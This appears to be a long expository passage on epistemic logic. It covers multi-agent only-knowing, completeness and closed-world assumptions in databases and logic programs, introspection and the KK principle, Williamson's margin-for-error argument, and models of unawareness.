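Let B₁, N₁ and O₁ describe Alice, and B₂, N₂ and O₂ describe Bob. Suppose p is "Tweety flies" and Bob has the default

δ = ¬B₂¬p → p,

which means that Tweety flies unless Bob believes that it doesn't. If Alice knows that δ is all Bob knows, she can work out that he believes p, even if she has no opinion about Tweety herself. Halpern and Lakemeyer prove this in three steps:

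1. O₂δ → B₂p is provable, by the reasoning used for Tweety in the previous section.
2. Alice believes everything provable, so B₁(O₂δ → B₂p).
3. Her beliefs are closed under consequence, so B₁O₂δ → B₁B₂p.

To predict that Bob will conclude that Tweety flies, Alice needs to know that δ is all he believes. If she knows only that he believes δ, he might also believe that Tweety doesn't fly, and δ would then give him no reason to conclude that it does. Belle and Lakemeyer suggest that an agent could use such predictions to cooperate with another agent or to plan a strategy against it.

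Halpern found that both accounts extend to several agents, but that all the Halpern–Moses results for one agent carry over naturally only under K45, not S5. One problem with S5 is that an agent's ignorance can give her knowledge about another agent. Suppose Alice does not know q. In S5 whatever Bob knows is true, so he cannot know that she knows q, and Alice can work this out. If she learns q, she loses this knowledge about Bob, so we can no longer rank her states by how much she knows about everything outside her own mind. In K45, Bob can falsely believe that Alice believes q, so she can infer nothing about him from the fact that she doesn't.

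### The worlds that Alice can conceive of

N₁ concerns the worlds Alice has ruled out, so its definition needs a complete set of worlds she could have considered. For a single agent, these are all the truth assignments to the atoms. When Bob is also an agent, the facts about Alice's world include what he believes, and his beliefs may be about hers.

The numbers of worlds and epistemic states grow quickly even with one atom. If Bob has views only about p, there are two assignments, so he has four possible sets W, including the empty one. A world for Alice combines an assignment with one of Bob's states, which gives her eight worlds and 256 epistemic states. If Bob also has views about what Alice believes about p, he too has 256 states, and Alice has 512 worlds.

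The process is never complete. Suppose that every set of Bob's worlds were a possible state of Bob in one of Alice's worlds, and vice versa. By Cantor's theorem, any set has more subsets than members, so Alice would have more worlds than Bob and Bob would have more than Alice, which is impossible.

Halpern and Lakemeyer identify three features of Levesque's single-agent definition that an extension should try to preserve. W stays fixed when we evaluate N, the worlds inside and outside W always make up the same complete set, and any set of worlds can be W. Early attempts at an extension used *Kripke models*, in which each world is linked, for each agent, to the worlds that the agent considers possible there. Such a model may contain too few worlds. If it has only one world, p is true there, and Alice considers that world possible, then B₁p is true, and N₁p is also true because there are no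 other worlds in which to check it. This violates axiom A5, by which B₁p and N₁p cannot both be true when p could be false.

*All They Know* (Lakemeyer, 1993) avoids this by using a single model with a world for every consistent and complete description, written without N, of the facts and the agents' beliefs. Its axioms are complete for formulas in which no agent's N appears inside another agent's operators, and they are sufficient for the prediction about Tweety. But its semantics makes ¬O₁¬O₂p valid, so "p is not all that Bob knows" can never be all that Alice knows. This is strange, since Bob could truthfully tell her that.

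This happens because a state in this model must include any world that its members approximate arbitrarily closely. Take a world where p is all that Bob knows. Any finite part of its description also fits another world where Bob believes some further statement, one too complicated for that part to mention. So if Alice considers possible every world where Bob knows either more or less than p, she must also consider possible a world where he knows exactly p.

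Halpern's 1993 version allowed any Kripke model and made O₁¬O₂p satisfiable, but it had a different fault. It also identified Alice's conceivable worlds by descriptions without N. Two states of Bob can match in every such description even though he only knows p in one of them and not in the other. As a result, B₁¬O₂p and N₁¬O₂p can both be true, which means that "Bob does not only know p" is true in every world Alice considers possible and in every world she has ruled out, although it is possible for Bob to only know p.

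Halpern and Lakemeyer's later joint account addressed both faults by changing A5. The axiom should apply to any consistent statement about the world outside the agent's own mind, but which statements are consistent depends on the axioms, including A5. They broke the circle by adding an operator Sat, meaning "is satisfiable", to the language. Their new axiom is

Sat(¬α) → (N₁α → ¬B₁α),

where α is about anything except Alice's own beliefs. Further axioms determine which formulas are satisfiable. The worlds in their new model are complete descriptions in the full language, with N and Sat included. Not every set of worlds can be a state of Alice in this model, but any consistent α of this kind can be all that she knows, and they argue that this is the only part of the third feature that matters. Checking validity is no harder than in ordinary K45 with several agents.

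They were not entirely satisfied with their semantics, whose worlds are sets of formulas defined by the proof system itself, and wanted a more compelling one. They also thought that intuitions about nested claims of only knowing were not well grounded, which makes it hard to say what a semantics for such claims should get right.

In 2010, Belle and Lakemeyer replaced these descriptions with a construction of limited depth. At depth 1, Alice's state is a set of assignments, as in Levesque's logic. At depth 2, it is a set of pairs, each consisting of an assignment and a depth-1 state of Bob, and so on. A formula needs only as much depth as its nested operators require, and additional depth doesn't change which formulas are valid. At any fixed depth, the conceivable worlds form a definite set, and every subset of it can be Alice's state. This doesn't conflict with Cantor's theorem, because Alice's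 worlds contain only shallower states of Bob.

Bob only knows p in exactly one of his four states, the one that contains just the p world, and that state appears in two of the eight pairs from the example above. If Alice's state consists of the other six pairs, then O₁¬O₂p, the formula that Lakemeyer's model excluded, is true. Halpern's unwanted combination is impossible because each of the two pairs is either inside Alice's state or outside it.

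Belle and Lakemeyer also removed Sat from the proof system. They divided A5 into layers, so that the consistency test in each layer uses only the layers below it. A reviewer of Halpern and Lakemeyer's article had suggested such a scheme, but whether it was complete remained open. Belle and Lakemeyer proved that theirs is complete for the propositional logic. They also showed that the same formulas are valid in their semantics and in Halpern and Lakemeyer's.

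A cautious version of the secret example shows what the layers are for. Suppose Alice assumes that p is not all Bob knows, unless she believes that it is. If this rule is all she believes, she should conclude that p is not all he knows. The proof applies A5 to O₂p, which contains N₂. Lakemeyer's 1993 axioms don't allow this step. Halpern and Lakemeyer need Sat for it, while Belle and Lakemeyer use the second layer.

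Their semantics also covers "some" and "every", which the earlier accounts did not. Its main limitation is that no fixed depth can represent common knowledge, which involves beliefs about beliefs without end. A fixed depth also rules out infinite knowledge bases whose sentences have unbounded depth. Aucher and Belle later returned to Kripke models in *Multi-Agent Only Knowing on Planet Kripke* (2015).

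## When the absence of a belief justifies a conclusion

Moore's argument that he has no brother depends on the premise that he would know if he had one, and he cannot use his logic to check whether that premise is true. A premise of this form, "if this were true, I would know it", is a *completeness assumption*. Some are true because somebody arranged things that way, others are true because of how people come to know things, and many are false.

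### Statistics and self-knowledge

Suppose a keeper looks after 100 birds, of which 95 can fly, and knows about four of the five that can't. Either of two statements would lead him to infer that any other bird can fly:

- Most birds here can fly.
- If a bird here could not fly, I would know it.

It is true that most of the birds can fly, but false that the keeper already knows every flightless one. If he infers from either statement that the fifth flightless bird can fly, he is wrong. Using the first statement, he reasoned sensibly from true premises and was unlucky, whereas using the second, he relied on a false premise. After discovering the fifth bird, he can still believe that most of the birds can fly. But as Moore observes, nobody can believe that they already know every flightless bird and also accept a new one.

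Conversely, if only five of the 100 birds can fly and the keeper has a complete list of the other 95, the first statement is false and the second is true. Denecker and colleagues use a similar comparison to show that neither statement implies the other.

McDermott nevertheless described his formula about birds as meaning "most birds can fly", and Reiter made the same substitution when he designed his default rules. Brachman and Levesque's later lecture slides (2005) distinguish "most P's are Q's", a statistical default, from "if a P was not a Q, you would know it", a default based on familiarity, which they illustrate with the older brother example.

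Denecker and colleagues use two well-known examples to show what the substitution gets wrong. In the first, most Republicans are hawks and most Quakers are doves. Nobody is both, and some people are neither. Richard Nixon was a Republican and a Quaker. Someone who knows only this has no good reason to call him either a hawk or a dove. The encoded rules do not allow this neutrality:

- If Nixon is a Republican, and I do not believe that he is not a hawk, then he is a hawk.
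- If Nixon is a Quaker, and I do not believe that he is not a dove, then he is a dove.

An agent with no opinion on whether Nixon is a hawk or a dove would have to conclude that he is both, which is impossible. The rules therefore allow two sets of beliefs, one in which Nixon is a hawk and one in which he is a dove. Denecker and colleagues compare choosing between them to tossing a coin, and both sets could be wrong.

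The encoded rules amount to "if Nixon were not a hawk, I would know it" and "if Nixon were not a dove, I would know it". He cannot be both, so if the agent can't rule out that he is a hawk or that he is a dove, at least one of these statements is false. This holds even if the statistics about Republicans and Quakers are true.

Now suppose that all Quakers are Republicans, that 95% of Republicans are hawks and that 95% of Quakers are doves. These figures are consistent only if at most one Republican in nineteen is a Quaker, so the figure for Republicans is weak evidence about Quakers. It is now reasonable to infer that Nixon is a dove, but the encoded rules still give both answers. Their author can add a condition that switches off the rule about Republicans for known Quakers, but the original rules do not imply that condition.

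In the second example, the encoded rules miss a reasonable conclusion. Most Swedes are blond, most Japanese people have black hair, and Boris is either Swedish or Japanese but not both. He probably has blond or black hair. If at least 90% of each group has its typical hair colour, then at least 90% of the two groups combined have blond or black hair. But one of Reiter's rules requires the agent to have derived that Boris is Swedish, and the other that he is Japanese. The agent has derived neither, so it concludes nothing about his hair. It needs a separate rule for people who are Swedish or Japanese. If we then learn that Boris has black hair, it seems reasonable to guess that he is Japanese, but that takes another rule.

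Denecker and colleagues extend this point to Moore's logic, where the result depends on how one writes the rule. If it begins "if I believe that Boris is Swedish", the agent again concludes nothing. If it begins "if Boris is Swedish", following the pattern of McDermott's formula for birds, it applies in each world of W where Boris is Swedish, and the agent concludes that his hair is blond or black. Neither version lets the agent guess that a black-haired Boris is Japanese. Once the agent believes that he is not blond, the rule about Swedes no longer applies, so W still contains worlds in which he is a black-haired Swede.

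### Assumptions that are true by design

An agent can sometimes justify a conclusion by assuming that its knowledge of a subject is complete. Denecker and colleagues give the example of an airport customs database that records a passenger's nationality only if the passenger is not American, so a passenger with no recorded nationality is American. This inference would be correct even if nine passengers in ten were foreign, because it depends on the recording convention and not on how common Americans are. If a clerk forgets to record a French passenger's nationality, the conclusion is wrong because the completeness assumption is false for that passenger.

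Other conventions work the same way. A department can announce that it meets on Wednesdays at noon unless it gives notice of another time. Brachman and Levesque mention a city's speed limit, which applies unless something indicates otherwise. They also give the example of someone who says that there is a gas station two blocks east. The listener can assume that it is open, since a helpful speaker would have said so if it were closed.

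In 1978 Reiter described a general version for databases, the *closed-world assumption*, under which a statement is false unless there is a reason to believe it. A railway timetable works this way, because it lists the trains that run and leaves out all those that don't. In the notation of autoepistemic logic, the assumption is

¬Bp → ¬p

for every atom p. This is equivalent to p → Bp, so the closed-world assumption is the older-brother premise applied to everything the database covers.

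Logic programs have a related device. A logic program consists of facts and if-then rules, and languages such as Prolog answer a question by searching for a proof. With *negation as failure*, the program accepts "not p" when its search for a proof of p fails. Take a program for a shop with one rule and one fact:

- The shop is open if it is a weekday and not a holiday.
- It is a weekday.

The program finds no proof that today is a holiday, so it concludes that the shop is open. In 1978 the computer scientist Keith Clark justified this step by reading the rules as complete definitions, with "if" meaning "if and only if". Since no rule makes today a holiday, it follows that today is not one. In 1987 Michael Gelfond showed that one can instead read "not a holiday" as "I do not believe that it is a holiday". The program can then conclude that the shop is open without concluding that today is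 not a holiday.

Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz later developed a language with two kinds of negation, *default* negation for "there is no reason to believe p" and *strong* negation for "there is reason to believe that p is false". For example, a pharmacy program that dispenses penicillin when it has no reason to believe that a patient is allergic will give it to patients who were never asked about allergies. If the rule uses strong negation instead, the program needs evidence that the patient is not allergic. Fandinno, Faber and Gelfond (2021) explain in *Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications* that a programmer can use both negations to apply the closed-world assumption to the relations that a database fully covers and leave the others open.

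### What holds in every belief set

A program that includes an "or" may have several *belief sets*, each a minimal collection of facts that satisfies its rules. Default negation tests one belief set at a time, which can give the wrong result.

Suppose a security log shows that Ann or Ben has a key and does not mention Carl. This gives two belief sets, one in which Ann has a key and one in which Ben does. Under the closed-world rule, anyone not believed to have a key has none. So Ben and Carl have no key in the first belief set, and Ann and Carl have none in the second. The program therefore correctly concludes that Carl has no key, but it also concludes that at least one of Ann and Ben has none, although nothing in the log rules out both having one.

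Gelfond introduced *epistemic specifications* in 1991. They add belief operators to rules so that a rule can refer to all the belief sets at once. With these operators, we can write the closed-world rule as "a person has no key if no belief set gives them one", which applies to Carl but not to Ann or Ben.

Gelfond's main example is a college that awards scholarships under four rules:

1. Students with high grades are eligible.
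2. Students from underrepresented groups with fair grades are eligible.
3. Students with low grades are not eligible.
4. If these rules do not settle a student's eligibility, the committee interviews the student.

All the college knows about Mike is that his grades are fair or high. It can't tell whether he is eligible, so it should interview him. The obvious way to write the fourth rule is "interview the student if there is no reason to believe that the student is eligible and no reason to believe that the student is ineligible". As Truszczyński (2011), in *Revisiting Epistemic Specifications*, explains, this fails because the program applies the rule within each belief set separately:

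- Mike has high grades and is eligible.
- Mike has fair grades, and the committee interviews him.

In the first belief set his eligibility is settled, so there is no interview. The two belief sets differ on whether to interview him, so the program answers "unknown".

Gelfond's version uses an operator that he writes as K and that corresponds to B:

¬B(eligible) ∧ ¬B(ineligible) → interview.

Bφ now means that φ is true in every belief set. A collection of belief sets is a *world view* if the rules produce exactly that collection when we use it to evaluate B, so a world view is another kind of fixed point. We can find Mike's world view in three steps.

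1. Nothing suggests that Mike has low grades, so no belief set makes him ineligible, and B(ineligible) is false.
2. Suppose B(eligible) is true. The interview rule then does not apply, and one belief set contains only the fact that Mike has fair grades. He is not eligible in that set, which contradicts the supposition.
3. So B(eligible) is false too. The rule applies in both belief sets, and both include the interview.

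The program now concludes that the committee should interview Mike. A further rule can use this result, for instance to make an appointment for anyone the program believes should be interviewed. Moore's logic gives the same answer from these premises because his B already refers to every world in W. Logic programs needed the extra operator because default negation refers to a single belief set.

The operator also brought back the problem of self-supporting beliefs. Under the early definition, the rule "p if Bp" has a second world view that contains p, just as Bp → p has a second expansion in Moore's logic. This surprised the researchers who proposed the definition. Few people would write such a rule, but sensible rules can have the same effect. Suppose a computer counts as compromised if it receives data from a computer that the program believes to be compromised. If two computers exchange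 data only with each other, one world view contains the unsupported belief that both are compromised. Gelfond tried for some years to correct the definition, gave up, and tried again in 2011. Fandinno and colleagues compare the many definitions that followed.

Programs can also use the operator to look for plans that work despite ignorance. Fandinno and colleagues discuss an agent that wants to kill a turkey but doesn't know whether its gun is loaded, and can't load a gun that is already loaded. Loading and then firing is not a safe plan because the first step may be impossible, so the agent should pull the trigger, load, and pull the trigger again. The first pull leaves the gun unloaded whatever its initial state, so the plan works in every belief set.

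### Pigs, thrips and telephones

Outside databases, an agent has no guarantee that its information is complete. In *Towards Realistic Autocognitive Inference* (2006), Fabrizio Morbini and Lenhart Schubert consider how a person would answer "Do pigs have wings?" The person could answer no by assuming that if any creature has wings, this follows from what they know. Morbini and Schubert call that assumption "blatantly unrealistic", since only someone with exhaustive knowledge of the world's creatures could have grounds for it. They also reject the usual logical definition of knowing, under which an agent knows whatever it could eventually infer. In their definition, an agent knows what a quick search of its memory can find.

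Finding no wings in one's mental picture of a pig justifies concluding that pigs have none only if one would expect to know about any wings they had. Many people would also find no appendix there, but they would be right to say they don't know whether pigs have one. People can expect to know about an animal's major parts, such as wings and legs, but only if the animal is familiar. Asked whether thrips have wings, most people would say they don't know.

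The authors programmed their solution in EPILOG, a reasoning system, with these premises:

- Pigs are a natural kind.
- Wings are a major kind of body part.
- EPILOG is familiar with pigs.
- If EPILOG is familiar with a natural kind, and that kind has a major kind of body part, then EPILOG knows that it does.

The system searches its memory for the belief that pigs have wings, does not find it, and answers "no". It would also find no belief that thrips have wings, but without the premise that it is familiar with thrips, it has no basis for answering "no". That answer would be wrong, since many thrips have wings.

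Whether a particular pig, Gerda, has wings is a harder question. In the program, "pigs have wings" means that all pigs have them, so denying it leaves open that some pigs, perhaps including Gerda, do. Morbini and Schubert strengthened the fourth premise to say that if a familiar kind had a major part even in some cases, EPILOG would know it. They also added that if a kind never has a certain part, no member of the kind has it. With these changes, the answer for Gerda is also "no".

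Their second implemented example asks whether the phone rang during a certain period. Again, a system cannot answer "no" merely because it has no record of a ring, since nobody hears every phone. The program has the following premises:

- Throughout the period, EPILOG was within earshot of the phone, conscious and able to hear normally.
- If a phone rings while these conditions hold, EPILOG hears it.
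- If EPILOG has heard something, it knows that it has heard it.

An agent that finds no knowledge of having heard a ring can conclude that the phone did not ring. One premise of this inference is that the agent would remember a ring. Morbini and Schubert say that people remember meaningful sounds, such as speech or a ringing phone, for hours or more, so the premise would not work for a phone call last spring. Some of the other conditions can also rest on completeness assumptions. For example, an agent that keeps track of when it falls asleep and wakes up can infer that it was conscious from having no record of sleep.

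Both programs gave their answers "with probability 1" because their premises allow no exceptions. In reality, the phone might have rung too softly, or the agent might have forgotten. Morbini and Schubert acknowledge this and propose to make such premises probabilistic. Even without probabilities, their premises are better than a blanket assumption because one can check them separately. For example, someone who was wearing earplugs can give up the premise that they would have heard the phone.

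### How to use the assumption in a proof

Like the older-brother argument, the pig and phone arguments use *modus tollens* to infer ¬p from p → Bp and ¬Bp. But an agent must not try to *prove* the completeness assumption p → Bp by supposing p.

A common way to prove "if p, then q" is to suppose p, derive q and then drop the supposition. The EPILOG system could try this with "if pigs have wings, I know that they do". It would add "pigs have wings" to its memory, search there and find it, and so would seem to have proved the conditional. Morbini and Schubert point out that this is unsound, since the search succeeds only because the system has just added the sentence.

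Supposing p means considering only the worlds where p is true, while W and the agent's beliefs stay the same. If the agent believes neither p nor ¬p, the assumption p → Bp is false in those worlds. Adding p to the agent's memory, by contrast, removes worlds from W. This makes Bp true, but it describes an agent that has learned p.

The mistake would lead an agent to contradict itself about anything it did not know. One of Morbini and Schubert's questions is whether Bill Clinton is sitting right now, and the sensible answer is "I don't know". Let p be "Clinton is sitting". By supposing p, the agent could "prove" p → Bp, and since it does not believe p, it would conclude that he is not sitting. By supposing ¬p, it could also "prove" ¬p → B¬p, and since it does not believe ¬p, it would conclude that he is sitting.

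## Whether an agent must know that it does not know

The older-brother argument takes its premise ¬Bp from introspection, and the logics described so far assume that introspection never fails, whether the agent has a belief or lacks one. Philosophers and economists have challenged this assumption in both cases. Their objections to introspection about knowledge differ from their objections to introspection about belief, so two operators are needed, B for belief and K for knowledge.

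### Belief

When a set of worlds W represents an agent's beliefs, negative introspection holds automatically, so the question is whether W is a good model of belief. Robert Stalnaker thinks it is. In a passage that Harvey Lederman quotes in his dissertation, *Uncommon Knowledge*, Stalnaker proposes that a mind represents only the possibilities it leaves open, and that its beliefs are whatever is true in all of them. Endless levels of belief about belief then take no extra work. Having a belief at six levels but not at the seventh would take more, because the mind would have to represent a possibility that differs from the others only at the seventh level.

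Lederman doubts that leaving a possibility open takes any effort. For every number n above 100 trillion, his beliefs allow that there are exactly n stars, though he has never represented most of these possibilities. Stalnaker's point about effort therefore gives little reason to think that people rule out every possibility in which they are wrong about their own beliefs.

Negative introspection rules out thinking one has a belief when one does not. As with consistent stable sets, an agent that lacked the belief would believe ¬Bp and so could not also believe Bp. Yet people seem to make this mistake. A man may sincerely say that his brother is honest, yet check every entry in the family accounts and secretly keep a second set of books. Whether he is a counterexample to the axiom depends on what a belief is. If beliefs are the states that guide what people do, he does not believe that his brother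 is honest, though he believes that he believes it. If a sincere declaration is enough for belief, he is right about himself and acts against his belief.

### Mistaking belief for knowledge

Knowledge gives a cleaner counterexample, because whether someone knows p depends partly on the world. Clara thinks she knows, from memory, that the last train leaves at eleven, as it did until last week, but it now leaves at ten. She doesn't know that it leaves at eleven, since nobody can know something false. Because she thinks she knows it, she also doesn't know that she doesn't. If p is "the last train leaves at eleven", both ¬Kp and ¬K¬Kp are true of her, so negative introspection for knowledge, ¬Kp → K¬Kp, fails. She has made no error of reasoning, and examining her own mind would not reveal the mistake.

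The same conflict appears in the formal logic when we assume that knowledge satisfies S5 (which includes negative introspection), that the agent believes whatever it knows (Kp → Bp), and that its beliefs are consistent.

1. Suppose the agent does not know p. By negative introspection, K¬Kp.
2. The agent believes what it knows, so B¬Kp.
3. Its beliefs are consistent, so it does not believe Kp.

Hence BKp → Kp, so no agent can falsely believe that it knows something. If the agent also takes its firm beliefs for knowledge, as Clara does, then Bp implies BKp, which implies Kp, which implies p. Every firm belief such an agent has is therefore true.

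Dropping one of the other assumptions doesn't help much. Clara's beliefs are consistent, so that assumption holds for her. Some philosophers deny that knowledge requires belief, because a nervous examinee can know the right answer without being confident of it. But if we kept negative introspection by denying this, Clara would know that she doesn't know when the train leaves while firmly believing that she does, which is harder to accept than a failure of the axiom.

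Hintikka rejected the axiom in *Knowledge and Belief* because of what follows from it. Since whatever one knows is true, p implies ¬K¬p. Negative introspection then turns ¬K¬p into K¬K¬p, so

p → K¬K¬p,

or "if p is true, the agent knows that p may be true for all it knows". Let p be "the last train leaves at ten". This is true, so Clara should know that her information leaves it open, but she is sure that it doesn't. Any fact at all would give her knowledge about the limits of her own knowledge, and Hintikka thought this obviously wrong.

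In terms of worlds, the axiom depends on what makes one world possible from another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists and computer scientists often interpret knowledge as the ability to tell worlds apart. If Zoe cannot tell a yard with a silent dog from a yard with no dog, she cannot tell the second from the first either, so this relation always holds in both directions. Hintikka instead counted a world as possible if it is compatible with what the agent knows, and that relation can hold in only one direction. In the world where the train still leaves at eleven, Clara knows that it does, which rules out ten, but in the world where it leaves at ten, nothing she knows rules out eleven.

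Hintikka accepted positive introspection, Kp → KKp, which philosophers now call the *KK principle*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs his argument, which concerns a demanding kind of knowledge that requires conclusive evidence. Evidence for p is conclusive if no further inquiry could give one a reason to stop believing p. If someone's evidence for p left open that she does not know p, further inquiry could reveal that she doesn't. This would be a reason to stop believing p, so her evidence would not be conclusive. Conclusive evidence for p therefore also allows her to know that she knows p. The argument does not extend to ignorance, because a person who lacks conclusive evidence may have no sign that it is missing.

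### The tree and the margin for error

Timothy Williamson argued that positive introspection for knowledge is false too. If he is right, negative introspection for knowledge also fails, because it implies the KK principle when whatever the agent knows is true:

1. Suppose Kp. Then the agent cannot know ¬Kp, which is false. So ¬K¬Kp.
2. By negative introspection, the agent knows that it does not know ¬Kp. So K¬K¬Kp.
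3. Negative introspection read in reverse is ¬K¬Kp → Kp. The agent knows this axiom, so it can infer Kp from what it knows in step 2. So KKp.

In Williamson's example, Mr Magoo looks at a distant tree and tries to judge its height. His eyesight lets him rule out some heights, but he cannot tell the height to the inch. Let hᵢ mean that the tree is i inches tall, and suppose that it is in fact 600 inches tall. The argument has four premises:

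- *Start.* Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall.
- *Margin.* If the tree is i + 1 inches tall, Magoo does not know that it is not i inches tall: hᵢ₊₁ → ¬K¬hᵢ. He understands his own eyesight, so he knows this for every i.
- *Closure.* He knows whatever follows from what he knows.
- *KK.* If he knows something, he knows that he knows it.

The argument then climbs the tree an inch at a time.

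1. By the starting premise, K¬h₀.
2. By KK, KK¬h₀.
3. By the margin premise, he knows that if the tree were 1 inch tall, he would not know ¬h₀. But he knows that he does know ¬h₀. By closure, K¬h₁.
4. The same reasoning takes him from K¬h₁ to K¬h₂, and after 600 rounds to K¬h₆₀₀.

The tree is 600 inches tall, so he cannot know that it isn't. One of the premises must be false, and Williamson rejects KK.

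A simple model shows how an agent can know something without knowing that he knows it. Suppose that a tree is 600 inches tall and that Magoo's information always leaves open every height within 20 inches of the true one. He then knows that the tree is between 580 and 620 inches tall, and so knows that it is not 570. But for all he knows it is 590, and if it were, he could not rule out 570. He therefore does not know that he knows the tree is not 570 inches tall. Each further layer of knowledge widens the range by another 20 inches on either side, and at the thirtieth layer he can no longer rule out a height of 0.

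Magoo does not know that the tree isn't 585 inches tall. But for all he knows it is 620, in which case he would know that it isn't 585. So he, like Clara, does not know that he does not know. Her failure comes from a mistake about the train, whereas Magoo need not be mistaken about anything.

The margin premise is the controversial one. Williamson supports it with a *safety* condition, under which one knows p only if one's belief that p could not easily have been false. He applies this condition to a woman who feels freezing at dawn, warms up too slowly to notice, and feels hot by noon, while constantly considering how cold she feels. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, safety requires that she still feel cold a millisecond later, because the two moments are almost alike. If she always knew when she felt cold, then feeling cold at one moment would imply feeling cold at the next,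 and she would still feel cold at noon. So at some point in the morning she feels cold and is not in a position to know it.

Williamson's argument applies to any condition that one can gain or lose gradually, and beliefs can fade that way. In *Mentalism and Epistemic Transparency*, Declan Smithies calls a condition *transparent* if one is always in a position to know whether it obtains, and notes that if Williamson's argument works, the only transparent conditions are trivial ones that hold always or never. If so, an agent whose beliefs fade cannot always know what it believes. But the introspection axioms for B require only that the agent *believe* that it believes p. A margin for error restricts what counts as knowledge, not what anyone can believe, so positive introspection could hold for belief even if the argument defeats it for knowledge.

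### Replies to the margin argument

Some critics deny that knowledge requires safety, the condition that the belief could not easily have been false. Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh describe someone drinking a glass of water beside a woman who has just won the lottery. Had she lost, as she very nearly did, she would have poisoned the water out of spite. The drinker's belief that the water is pure could easily have been false, yet he seems to know it. If knowledge does not require safety, the margin premise loses its support. Brian Weatherson and Earl Conee answer only the argument about feelings. They hold that feeling cold is the same state as believing that one feels cold, so the belief could not easily have been false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this does not rescue the KK principle, because one can believe that one knows p without knowing p.

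Stalnaker rejects the margin premise and compares knowing to reading a measuring instrument that works properly. Suppose an instrument normally errs by at most 20 inches and shows 620 for the tree, which is exactly 600 inches tall. In normal conditions, anyone who reads it knows that the tree is at least 600 inches tall, and so knows that it is not 599, even though that is only an inch less than its true height. The KK principle holds here because the instrument shows 620 in every world the reader leaves open, so she has the same knowledge in all of them. The drawback is that she counts as knowing something that a slightly larger error would have made false.

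Daniel Greco defends the KK principle on similar grounds. On his account, roughly, a person knows p if conditions are normal and, in normal conditions, she would be in her present state only if p were true. To get from knowing p to knowing that one knows it, conditions must be normally normal as well as normal. Carter (2019), in *Higher order ignorance inside the margins*, considers this assumption about normality implausible and argues that counterexamples to KK return without it. For example, an instrument's error might count as normal while a slightly larger one would not.

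Nilanjan Das and Bernhard Salow think that people find out whether they know something by thinking about the thing itself. Clara, for example, would consult her memory of timetables rather than search her mind for a state of knowing. They argue that this account of self-knowledge supports a version of the KK principle even if knowledge is just reliable belief. The tree argument is valid, so anyone who accepts this must reject one of its other premises, most obviously the margin premise.

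The dispute is still open. Amia Srinivasan's *Are we luminous?* defends the margin premise against the charge that it needs an implausible reading of safety. Goodman and Salow's *Taking a chance on KK* uses a puzzle about knowledge and objective chance to give a different argument against the principle, and examines how its defenders could respond. Those who reject the margin premise would still have to answer this second argument.

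The paradox of the surprise examination adds some independent evidence against the KK principle. A teacher tells the pupils that they will have a surprise exam during the term. They rule out the last day, since they would expect the exam by the evening before, then the second-to-last day, and so on until no day remains. Ruling out the last day seems right, but by the tenth day back the reasoning has clearly gone wrong. Ruling out each further day requires the pupils to know that they know the earlier steps. If each layer of knowledge is harder to get than the one below, the reasoning should gradually weaken. Under the KK principle, knowing something guarantees knowing that one knows it, so the added layers would not weaken the reasoning at all.

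### Unawareness

Clara and Magoo are each considering a question, Clara about a train and Magoo about a height. But an agent may never have thought of p at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that standard epistemic logic assumes from the start that its atoms cover every proposition the agent could consider, so new ones cannot be added later.

*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) borrows an example from the economist Oliver Hart, who failed to foresee that city regulations would prevent him from putting his driveway where he wanted it. It seems absurd to say he knew that he didn't know this, since the matter had never occurred to him. The axiom of negative introspection, ¬Kp → K¬Kp, rules out such a case, because an unaware agent satisfies ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬Kp. The same holds with B in place of K.

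Dropping negative introspection and keeping the rest of the possible-worlds account is an inadequate remedy, as Dekel and colleagues show with a story about Dr Watson. If a man breaks into a house (state a), the dog barks. If a dog breaks in (state b), the cat howls. In state c, nobody breaks in. In a and b, Watson hears the noise and knows which intruder it is. In c he hears nothing, does not notice that the silence is significant, and considers all three states possible.

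At c he does not know that there is a human intruder. He also does not know that he doesn't know it, because state a is open to him and in a he would know. So he seems unaware of a human intruder, and c is the only state where this happens. He can never know that he is in c, because all three states are open to him there. Since he fails to know it in every state, he always knows that he does not know "I am in c", so he is not unaware of c. But c is the event of his being unaware of a human intruder, so he has in mind something he supposedly never thought of.

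#### The theorem

Dekel and colleagues turned this difficulty into a general result. Let Ω be the set of all states, and call any set of states an *event*, so that the event E occurs at the states in E. K(E) is the set of states where the agent knows that E has occurred, U(E) is the set where it is unaware of E, and ¬E contains the states outside E. They impose three conditions for every event E:

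- *Plausibility.* An agent that is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E).
- *KU introspection.* The agent never knows that it is unaware of E: K(U(E)) = ∅.
- *AU introspection.* An agent that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).

KU introspection prevents an agent from knowing which thing it is unaware of, but the agent may still know that there is something it is unaware of. The last condition is *necessitation*, K(Ω) = Ω, under which the agent always knows an event that occurs in every state. Necessitation holds whenever knowledge is defined as truth throughout a set of open worlds.

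1. Take any state in U(E). By AU introspection, it is also in U(U(E)).
2. Apply plausibility to the event U(E). At this state, the agent does not know that it does not know U(E), so the state is in ¬K¬K(U(E)).
3. By KU introspection, K(U(E)) is empty, so ¬K(U(E)) is the whole of Ω. The state is therefore in ¬K(Ω).
4. By necessitation, no state is in ¬K(Ω). So U(E) has no members.

The agent is never unaware of anything. The proof does not use negative introspection, so dropping that axiom does not allow for unawareness.

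Abandoning necessitation is not enough either. If the agent knows every consequence of what it knows, step 3 already implies that an agent unaware of even one thing knows nothing. Under the weaker principle that an agent aware of p knows obvious truths about it, such as "p implies p", an agent unaware of one thing is unaware of everything. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, nevertheless attributes the problem to necessitation and proposes a revised version that is compatible with unawareness.

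Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to two assumptions. The first is that states describe the world completely, so each proposition is true or false in every state. The second is that an agent's knowledge of a proposition depends only on the set of states where it is true. They suggest dropping the first. A state as Hart saw it before building would leave out the regulations, so "the city forbids this driveway" would be neither true nor false there.

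#### Do the conditions have to hold everywhere?

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, accept the theorem but deny that it shows what the title of the original paper claims. Some states in a model represent situations the modeller wants to describe, while others are included only because the agent cannot rule them out. The arguments for the three conditions support them in states of the first kind, but the proof requires them in every state.

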